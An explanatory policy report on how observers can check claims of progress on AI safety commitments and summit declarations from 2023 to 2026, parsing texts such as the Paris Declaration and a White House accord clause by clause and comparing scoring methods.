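# Verifying Progress Claims in AI Safety Commitments and Summit Declarations

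## What gets announced and what stays unpublished

In AI policy, a progress claim is a public statement that a government or company has kept, partly kept or advanced a promise about AI safety. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and President Xi of China had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his statement but cites no agreed text.

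The promises behind such claims take two main forms. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A declaration is a text that governments, sometimes with companies, adopt to state shared aims; it is not a treaty. Those who sign either one are called signatories.

Most of these texts date from 2023 or later. In July 2023 the White House obtained safety promises from leading US developers, and that November the United Kingdom held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026), several countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration there on managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and 88 countries and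 international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. In November 2026 President Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, for the Paris Declaration.

Few AI safety commitments and summit declarations require signatories to show what they did afterwards. Signatories announce progress when and how they like, and the test results, minutes or agreements behind an announcement often stay private.

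### Outputs, activities and results

An output claim is a claim that somebody produced a thing, such as a document or an institute, so anyone can check it by looking for that thing. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits the early summits with several outputs. Governments founded the first national AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, ten members later formed a network, and an interim International AI Safety Report came out at Seoul.

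It is worth checking who signed a declaration, even when the answer seems obvious. After the Paris meeting, Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone) on three priorities. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign. The published lists of signatories also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. Canada described its list as open to new endorsements, which explains the three extra governments (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch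 one.

Confirming that an announced institute or policy exists is only limited evidence of progress. An institute can have hardly any staff, and a company can publish a long policy that it is free to rewrite at any time.

An activity claim states that somebody did something, such as running tests or sharing information. At Bletchley, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a group of governments and developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed that public agencies would test new models before and after release. If one of these companies later announces that such a test took place, the evidence is in the testers' and the company's files. An outsider cannot see which version of the model the testers had, for how long, whether the company had switched its safeguards off for them, what they found, or whether anyone changed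 the model as a result. The statement "government testers examined our model" would be true whether the testers had an afternoon with a chatbot or three months with full access.

Information-sharing commitments leave even less public evidence. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to a speech by Bessent covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If a year passes with no public mention of the channel, there may have been no serious incident, or several that one side reported privately, or several that neither side reported.

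A result claim is a statement that something in the world improved, such as fewer fake videos reaching voters or a model becoming less likely to help someone build a weapon. Even access to every file would not be enough to verify it, because the claim rests on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A platform can count the fakes it found and removed, but a rising count could mean either that it has become better at finding fakes or that more are circulating. To tell which, it would need to know how many fakes went undetected.

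When a harm is rare and severe, it is hard to tell from its absence whether a safety programme works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 1% a year and that a programme cuts it to 0.5%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% without the programme (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 95% with it (0.995 to the tenth power), so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence that the programme worked. Models also grow more capable over time, so the total danger can rise even when a safeguard works.

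### Assessment and verification

Much of what outsiders know about progress comes from self-reports, which are signatories' own accounts of what they have done. OpenAI published one for the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, as an update on its voluntary commitments. It said that, following the Bletchley summit, it had published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on tracking severe risks from its models and deciding when to release them. This is an output claim, and anyone can find the document.

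OpenAI described the promise less precisely, calling itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed. The company may have meant the separate testing arrangement it joined at the same summit.

Checking the word "following" in its account also requires a baseline, meaning what the signatory was already doing before it made the promise. If OpenAI was already writing its framework before the summit, the framework is real but the summit played little part in it. Similarly, a company that already did six of eight promised things when it signed, and now does all eight, has made progress on two. Without a baseline, an observer can establish that a signatory does what it promised, but not that the promise changed anything.

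Assessment means judging a claim from what the claimant and others have made public, while verification means checking it against evidence that the claimant does not control or select. The difference is where the evidence comes from, and it has little to do with how careful the examiner is. A researcher who spends months scoring a company's published reports against fixed criteria is assessing, while an inspector who spends one day at the company and picks test logs at random is verifying, even if she does it badly. Selection matters as much as control. If a company hands over twenty genuine test reports and withholds the twenty-first, an examiner who reads only those twenty can get a false picture.

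An assessor can conclude that the public evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does not bear on it. In the last case the claim may still be true, since the company may have done the work and published nothing. A company with good writers and a mediocre safety team can also look better on paper than one with mediocre writers and a good safety team. A verifier can get closer to whether the claim is true, as far as her access to unpublished evidence allows.

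Almost all the evidence for an output claim can be public. If a company claims to have published a policy, the policy itself, with a dated copy in an independent web archive, is nearly all the evidence there could be. Much more of the evidence for activity claims stays unpublished, and most of the dispute over AI promises concerns activities.

Official copies of the Paris text differ in whether they mention verification. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the matters on which results are urgent, but the Canadian copy omits it from the same sentence.

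### The main instruments

Six texts stand behind many of the claims that observers try to check. None carries a legal penalty of its own.

| Instrument | Who signed | Duty to report progress | Named checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies, with others joining later | None on the commitments as a whole; a public report on each significant new model | None |
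| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None |
| Munich AI elections accord, February 2024 | 27 technology companies | No dated report; a general promise of transparency to the public | None; the Munich Security Conference convenes the signatories |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | A published safety framework from each company, and public transparency about putting the commitments into practice | None |
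| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None to the public; reports go to a committee of each company's board | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company, but no particular one |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | No date for a report; a promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings from evaluations | None |

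The most concrete duty in the Seoul commitments is to publish a safety framework, a company's policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted 16 companies that promised to do this, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). An outsider can look for a framework and read it. The elections accord is harder to check. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* sets out eight commitments, several of which begin with "seeking to" or "supporting". The conference organises meetings for the signatories but does not claim any role in checking them.

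Of the six texts, only the White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits every signatory company to an outside examiner. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company works with an independent auditor or evaluator who checks whether its safety controls function, but that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that the accord is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing". The Paris signatories also call for independent evaluation but don't say who should do it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, judged that the Paris text lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

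A text also gives an observer no information about companies that did not sign it. Google and Meta signed at the White House but not in Paris. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both of the autumn 2026 texts, so an observer assessing a claim that "the industry" has made progress on either one first needs to check who signed it.

### Why signatories hold things back

Some material is dangerous to publish. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the safeguards its developer places around it. A company that explains in detail how it guards its weights helps anyone trying to steal them. Tests of dangerous abilities raise the same problem, because a full record of how testers got a model to give instructions for a weapon would teach others to do it. The Paris Declaration allows for this concern with the word "non-sensitive",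 but it doesn't define what is sensitive or specify who decides. Security is a good reason to withhold details, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place, its date, the model's name and a one-line outcome.

Companies also withhold test results to protect commercial secrets, and this is not always a pretext. Rivals read safety reports, and an account of a test can reveal that an unreleased model exists, roughly what it can do and when the company plans to sell it. Disclosing a failed test can also bring bad publicity that helps competitors and give evidence to anyone who sues the company, risks it can avoid by not running the test. The Seoul commitments make some allowance for these concerns. They call for public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also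 ask companies to share what they cannot publish with trusted parties such as their home governments.

Governments also receive much information on condition that they keep it confidential. Confidentiality gives a company reason to report a break-in early and in full, rather than wait for its lawyers to review a report that may reach the press. It also means that government testers may examine a model, conclude that the company's claim is true, and be unable to show anyone else why. Others can then assess the testers' statement but cannot verify it.

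Diplomacy is another reason to keep details unpublished. Two governments may accept the same sentence because each can explain it differently at home, and a detailed public text would force them to agree on what the words mean. Ten days before his CNBC interview, Bessent said of the United States and China that "our interests will not always coincide", and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Leaders with such reservations may find an unwritten understanding easier to reach than a written one, and they will also find it easier to drop.

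The remaining possibility is that a signatory has little to show. Nobody offers this as an explanation, and from outside it looks like discretion.

An observer can infer more from a signatory's silence when publishing would have few drawbacks. If it had none, the signatory with the best record would publish so that nobody took it for average. The next best would then have the same reason to publish, and so on, until only those with nothing to show stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Signatories may hold back to protect security, trade secrets, confidences or diplomatic relations, so the process stops partway. Silence about the details of a weapons test therefore proves very little. But a signatory can usually give the date of a test or the name of an outside evaluator without much harm, so if it withholds even that, it is much more reasonable to suspect that it has little to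 show.

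## Turning an announcement into statements that can be checked

An observer has to work out what a signatory promised before judging whether it kept the promise. Announcements often combine several promises and leave out the date, the amount or who is supposed to act. The observer can identify what was promised by reading the original text clause by clause and writing out each promise in a fixed form. This is best done before looking for evidence, because a vague promise is easy to reinterpret to fit what the signatory did later.

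### Starting from the original text

News reports are useful for learning that a text exists, but a poor basis for judging it. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, gave the same totals as Canada's list of signatories to the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, and that list is shorter than the Dutch government's. The reporter did nothing wrong, but a reader relying on the article would not think to check whether Japan or the United Kingdom, which both signed, had kept the promise.

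Paraphrase can also change the promise. According to BetaKit, the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. In the declaration, they commit to putting in place mechanisms that can shut a model down, but they make no promise about when they would use them. A company that built such a mechanism but left a misbehaving model running would therefore meet the commitment it signed, though not the one BetaKit reported.

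A single prefix can change what a commitment requires. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, has "unintended", which is surely what the companies meant. Duball also calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so an observer who searches under both names could easily count it twice.

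The original document may be published somewhere unexpected. President Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one page of signatures. An observer checking the Paris Declaration needs every official copy, because the copies don't all match.

### Seven slots

An observer can turn a promise into something checkable by using its text to answer seven questions: who will act, what they will do, what they will do it to, how much of it, by when, what evidence will show that they did it, and what they were already doing (the baseline).

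A company might announce, "We are strengthening outside testing of our models." The actor is "we", which could mean a whole corporation or one laboratory inside it. The act is strengthening and the object is outside testing, but the other four slots are empty. A more checkable version would be, "From 1 March, Company A will give two outside testers four weeks with each new model before release, and will publish the dates." This version lacks only the baseline, which an observer can look for by finding out how long testers had with the company's earlier models.

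Each act needs its own row because a company can keep one promise and break another. In December 2026, for example, the companies behind the White House accord agreed in a single sentence to form an internal team and hire an external auditor.

The observer fills each slot only with the signatory's own words. If the text has no date, she writes "none", even if people at the press conference seemed to expect action by spring. She can still set her own review date, such as the first anniversary of the Paris promises, as long as she labels it as hers and doesn't accuse a signatory of missing a deadline it never accepted.

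Last, she writes down what would count as a breach of each promise. If she cannot think of one, she can set the sentence aside as a statement of opinion. The rest can become indicators, which are narrow questions she can answer from evidence, like the 30 that Jennifer Wang and colleagues used to score companies on their White House commitments.

A missing detail in a promise, such as a date, is itself a finding. Anyone can report the gap without seeing internal files and ask the signatory to fill it. A press office could fill many such gaps in one email, and a refusal is worth recording too.

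### What verbs and qualifiers do

If a company writes "we will publish our test results by June" and has not published them by July, it has broken its promise. "We commit to publishing" sounds more solemn but means the same thing.

A company that says "we aim to publish" keeps its word by trying. To show a breach, an observer would need evidence from the company's own files that nobody there made a serious attempt. A single meeting might be enough to satisfy "we are committed to working on publication". "We recognise the importance of publishing" doesn't commit the company to any act, so the company could publish nothing for a decade without contradicting itself.

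Even a commitment with a strong verb is weaker without a date. If a company promises to publish but sets no date, an observer can only say that it has not done so yet. After five years that is a serious criticism, but the company can still answer that publication is coming.

Qualifiers need the same attention. If a company promises to do something "as appropriate" and the text doesn't say who judges that, the company decides. Limiting a promise to "non-sensitive" material excludes some material but leaves a firm promise about the rest. If a promise only requires action "consistent with existing practices", a signatory can keep it by carrying on as before.

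Drafters often have good reasons to limit a commitment. A company that promised to admit every outside evaluator would have to open its models to incompetent or hostile ones. But such limits can be checkable. If a company promises access to any evaluator on a list maintained by a government agency, it keeps out amateurs, and an observer can still tell when it turns away an evaluator it should have admitted.

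### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The declaration opens with shared interests and areas of consensus, including the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The word "immediate" is the closest the document comes to a deadline. The only calendar dates are those of a United Nations meeting in September and of the signing. The signatories "commit today" to establishing a framework for cooperation, but they don't say when they will establish it.

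In the first of the three strategic commitments that follow, "policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Only governments and companies are listed as signatories, so nobody signed for the researchers. Nobody is assigned to draft the framework, either. Because it is to build on existing frameworks, it would also be hard to tell when a common one existed. The signatories recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies, can help make evaluation methods comparable, but they do not ask it to do anything.

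The next promise is much firmer. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Further down, the developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models, and here the drafters used one qualifier after another. Set out slot by slot, the two promises look like this:

| Slot | Publishing evaluation findings | Supporting independent evaluation |
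|---|---|---|
| Who | "We", meaning all signatories, governments included | Developers of frontier models |
| Does what | Publish in a standard format | "Support" |
| To what | Non-sensitive findings of their own evaluations | Evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators |
| How much | All such findings, on a plain reading | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| By when | Empty | Empty |
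| Shown by what | The publications and the repository | Empty |
| Compared with what | Empty | "Existing practices and arrangements" |

An observer can check the publication promise from public sources by seeing whether at least two signatories use the same format and whether the repository has a public address. She can also look for gaps by comparing the repository with evaluations she knows about from elsewhere. If a company's launch document for a new model describes a test of its hacking ability, some finding from that test is evidently safe to publish and ought to appear in the repository. If it doesn't, the company should explain why.

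A government that runs no evaluations can still keep this promise without publishing anything. The repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the results of stress tests, but neither is required, so a repository containing only one benchmarking tool would arguably fulfil the promise.

A breach of the promise on independent evaluation is much harder to imagine. The sentence uses "appropriate" twice, and each time only the developer is in a position to judge what qualifies. "Support" could mean giving evaluators months of access or just answering their emails. A company with no outside evaluators on 9 November could say that refusing them is consistent with its existing practices. Almost the only clear breach would be for a company to refuse an evaluation after admitting that it was appropriate and proportionate and that the company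 had the arrangements for one.

The same sentence begins with a plainer promise to disclose what models can do, their limitations and their known risks. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the closing words about existing practices apply to this part too. The observer should record both readings and see which one the companies adopt. On the stricter reading, she can check whether each frontier model that the nine companies release after 9 November has a document covering all three subjects.

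The declaration's strongest language is in its second commitment, where signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These are standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the commitment requires nothing in a country without them. The declaration also does not specify which country's authorities count, which matters for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI because they are American companies and the United States did not sign.

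This sentence also includes "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but without "where appropriate". An observer could fairly argue that the companies have promised independent evaluation unconditionally. A company that had turned an evaluator away would point to the sentence that does include "where appropriate", since that one covers developers' own duties. The declaration gives no rule for deciding which sentence takes precedence, so a claim that a company has "met the Paris commitment on independent evaluation" means little until the company specifies which sentence it is referring to.

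Several of the remaining clauses don't name an action. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management and reporting lines that protect researchers. Despite the word "must", the developers have only recognised the importance of these measures, not committed to them. In the next sentence, they are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure.

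The promise of shutdown mechanisms is concrete, and it extends to training and to a company's internal use of a model. But the evidence would be inside the companies, and the promise covers only operations "within their control". Once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers.

The third commitment covers warnings and incident reports. The signatories call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential" but do not commit to deploying one. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They could explore the idea briefly, decide that a mechanism would not help and still have acted consistently with the text.

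Governments make one promise here that is easy to check. They commit to offer secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Employees have to be able to find a channel to use it, so each of the nine governments that keeps this promise will have to tell the public whom to contact. An observer can look for that notice in all nine countries in an afternoon. She should also check whether the channel existed before November, because a government that already had one can keep its promise without doing anything new. It will take years, and probably a few court cases, to find out whether people who use the channels are safe from retaliation.

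The signatories made no person or body responsible for following up on the declaration as a whole. National authorities are to oversee compliance with their own standards, a narrower task. BetaKit's reporter concluded it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and nothing in the declaration contradicts that.

### The White House accord

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

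1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
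4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

This list is more concrete than anything in the Paris text, since each layer is something a company either has or lacks. In September, however, most of the slots were empty. No layer had a date, and the evidence was reports to a company's own board. There was no baseline either, and Crowell & Moring pointed out that many developers already had internal safety teams. The firm also noted that the actor slot was loose, since far more companies deploy frontier models than train them and only six had signed.

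The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reported that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding". Lawmakers can attach fines to similar duties, but the companies agreed only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". Unless that happens, no court will rule on whether a company has kept the accord itself. Boards, auditors and outsiders will have to judge, and they may define a breach differently. An observer can avoid some of that argument by publishing her own definition before the deadline.

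A task force that Trump created in October now follows the accord's implementation. Four senior officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, chief technology officer at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The last of the companies' deadlines falls the day before, but the report covers AI in general, and the task force has no stated duty to list which companies met their deadlines.

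### The milestones of 3 December

On 3 December 2026, members of the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced dates. The dates filled the "by when" slot for the first time. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the White House statement covered an internal team, an external auditor, internal controls and a meeting of each company's board committee. Other outlets described the same agreement in ways that would lead to different verdicts.

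Reports of the commitment on internal controls differ on what is due by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that the companies agreed to announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" for them in place by 31 January. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, writes that the controls themselves are due by 31 January. A company that had written its standards by that date but had not yet switched on any monitoring would meet the commitment as CNA reports it, but not as LaCasse does. CNA's version is the better one to use because CNA quotes the White House directly on this point, while LaCasse paraphrases a report by the news site Semafor.

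Coverage of the same Semafor report also shows how a promise can sound firmer when journalists repeat it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the report as describing "official deadlines" for goals in a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" in his summary, although he adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

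The description of the auditor's job varies too. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls work, and in the December wording that CNA quotes, to "monitor model safety". According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the auditor will verify that the models are safe. An auditor who checks controls could honestly approve a company whose controls all work as designed but whose model is dangerous in a way the controls don't cover, whereas one who had undertaken to verify the model's safety could not.

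Using CNA's wording, and splitting the promise of a team and an auditor in two, an observer can set out in advance what would settle each milestone:

| Milestone | What would confirm it | What would refute it | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team by 31 December 2026 | The company names the team, its head and its starting date, and describes its job of checking the controls | The company or its staff disclose that no such team existed on that date | The company mentions "a dedicated team" without details, or gives an older team a new name |
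| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The company and the auditor each confirm the contract and its date | The company says in January that it is still choosing | The company says that it has hired a firm and does not name it |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls by 31 December 2026 | The company publishes a dated description of the steps | The date passes with no announcement | The company announces that it has a process and gives no steps |
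| Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The company publishes the standards, or a named auditor confirms that they applied on that date | The company or its auditor says in February that drafting continues | The company says that the standards exist and keeps them private |
| "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | The company gives the date of the meeting and the members' names | Records or testimony reveal that nobody tried to arrange a meeting | The committee has not met and the company says that it tried, or the company says nothing |

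A company's silence is proof of a missed milestone in only one of these cases, the announcement of a process by 1 January. A company can form a team, hire an auditor or write standards without telling anyone, so silence doesn't show whether it met those milestones. The board committee milestone is even harder to show as missed, because it states only an aim for the committee to meet, which a company can have even if the committee never does. Regulatory filings may provide some evidence, since companies with publicly traded shares have to name their board committees in them, but the filings need not reveal what a committee discussed.

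Another difficulty is that each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so during January the auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against. The milestone also covers only hiring, with no date for a first audit and no commitment to publish its conclusion. A company could therefore truthfully report on New Year's Day that it had met the milestone, even if its auditor had not started work. The milestone also leaves open whether the auditor is independent in any useful sense.

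An announcement that "the companies have met their deadlines" covers six companies and five milestones, so it contains thirty separate claims to check. The observer should also confirm which six companies are involved, because reports of the September signing list xAI, while reports of the December meeting list SpaceX. Both are Elon Musk's companies, and either could be the one that hires the auditor.

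Neither CNA nor LaCasse names an auditor in reporting the deadlines. LaCasse's article appeared on 4 December, almost four weeks before the first deadline, so the missing name is not evidence against any company.

### A short test: the Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House meeting, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles on AI. They grew out of a meeting he called in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and further confidential discussions arranged by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls them "a framework", Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) refers to values, and LaCasse refers to pledges and commitments. LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories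 and reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind them.

LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* quotes three of the ten principles: AI must serve human beings and the environment, it should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes other themes, including prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and opportunities in work and education.

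None of these commits anyone to an act that can be checked. The three that LBC quotes each have AI or its benefits as the subject of the sentence, so they don't identify who will act. They also give no specific action or deadline. The themes that IT-Online describes have the same gap. "Transparent by design" comes closest, because a company could turn it into a promise by stating what it will disclose about each model and when, but the principle leaves that to the company.

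According to IT-Online, the aim was to frame human values and limits for judging choices, and the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. A principle can serve that purpose with all seven slots empty, so it would be unfair to count the gaps as a drafting failure. But when a company says it has put the principles into practice, as the King hopes the industry will, that claim could be true of almost anything the company was already doing.

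Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested what putting them into practice would involve. According to IT-Online, he asked for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and for testing and monitoring as systems change. A company could act on the request for accountability by publishing the name of the executive responsible for each model at each stage. An observer could then check that list against the company's next model.

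## Scoring companies on their own public reports

An observer can score every signatory against the same indicators, which lets her compare companies that describe their work in very different terms. The scores also depend on her own choices about which sources to admit, how to interpret a company's silence, what to do when a promise does not fit a company's business, and whether to give partial credit.

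Two assessments from 2025 treated silence in much the same way but differed on the other three choices. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, rated the 27 signatories of the Munich elections accord on the accord's eight commitments. It rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met for each company, or marked it "not applicable".

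*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by summer 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and counted only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Companies earned 53% of the points on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% (25 of 30) and Apple lowest at 13% (4 of 30).

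### Which sources to admit

Both teams relied on the companies' own statements, but the Brennan Center used far fewer of them. Its analysts read each company's replies to three requests: a letter in May 2024 from Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee; an invitation to post an update on the accord's website, which appeared that September; and the Brennan Center's own email in December. They opened any links in the replies but searched no further, so a company got no credit for a good published policy on election fakes unless its replies mentioned or linked to it.

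The ratings therefore depend partly on how readily a company answers requests for information. While 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Across the three requests, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Their letters to Warner, which had no length limit, covered only 75%.

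Wang and colleagues collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model documentation instead of asking the companies for information. They then used the AI search service Perplexity to run an automated search for every pairing of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They reviewed hundreds of documents in all, but warn that their collection is incomplete because companies take documents down or bury them deep in their websites.

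The researchers left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its score by deciding what to publish. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means a damaging news story can never lower a score. They made at least one exception. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and for most of them the evidence was the government's list of members.

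In July 2024, for the first anniversary of the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review reporter Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise and invited researchers to comment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of work on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Merve Hickok of the University of Michigan School of Information thought the companies had good practices for their own products but were nowhere near good enough on governance or protecting rights.

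Asking companies directly can bring out work that their websites don't mention. But a press office chooses what to put in the reply, and Wang and colleagues note that the replies to Heikkilä were brief.

### What silence means

In the White House study, a company scored zero on an indicator if its documents fell short of the standard or if the researchers found no relevant documents. Apple scored 13%, meeting 4 of the 30 indicators, and its zeros were of both kinds. On 12 indicators, the researchers found evidence but judged it insufficient, as when Apple described red-teaming its models without saying which risks the testers covered. On the other 14, they recorded finding no relevant evidence.

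Some zeros probably understate what a company does. IBM sells services for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak valuable material. The researchers gave IBM no point for having an insider threat programme because it does not clearly disclose that it uses these services when training its own Granite models. IBM probably protects itself in this way too, but nothing it has published shows whether it does.

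The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains its rating rules and accurately names its lowest rating "Commitment not met or no information provided". But the company-by-company tables shorten this to "Commitment not met", which a reader who sees only the tables could easily take for a finding that the company broke its promise.

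By the analysts' own account, every "not met" rating went to a company that either sent no report (65.5% of these ratings) or sent one that skipped the commitment (34.5%). Anthropic, for example, told Warner about its work on seven commitments but left out the eighth, on educating the public, so it got "not met" for that one.

Counting silence against a company is easier to justify when the company has promised to disclose information. The Munich signatories had promised transparency to the public, so a company that ignored all three requests gave the Brennan Center some reason to doubt it on that commitment, though much less on the other seven. Of the eight White House commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could do everything it promised, publish nothing about it, and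 score zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that public evidence is still a reasonable test, since the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points on protecting model weights, which suggests others could disclose more without helping thieves.

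Their test is hardest to pass on promises that involve secrecy by design. The companies had agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with governments, and the researchers counted only information that was not already public. A company therefore had to show publicly that it had shared information privately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

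A company's score can depend on how the observer treats silence. Suppose a company is scored on 30 indicators. Public documents show that it met 16 and failed 2, and the observer finds nothing on the other 12.

| Treatment of the 12 silent indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 16 ÷ 30 | 53% |
| All are unknown | From 16 ÷ 30 to 28 ÷ 30 | 53% to 93% |
| Six do not apply and drop out; six count as failures | 16 ÷ 24 | 67% |
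| Six do not apply and count as met; six count as failures | 22 ÷ 30 | 73% |
| All drop out | 16 ÷ 18 | 89% |

Every row covers the same company and the same documents. Headlines of "53%" and "89%" would both be arithmetically correct, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

Dropping silent indicators is the worst of these rules, because it rewards a company for hiding bad news. If the company in the example withdrew the documents that reveal its two failures, its score would rise from 89% to 100%. Counting silence as failure removes that incentive, because withdrawing a document can't raise the score. This rule suits an observer who wants to push companies to disclose more. It is less suited to one who wants to know what a company did, because it treats missing evidence as evidence of inaction. For that purpose the range is the more accurate result, and a range as wide as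 53% to 93% is itself worth reporting.

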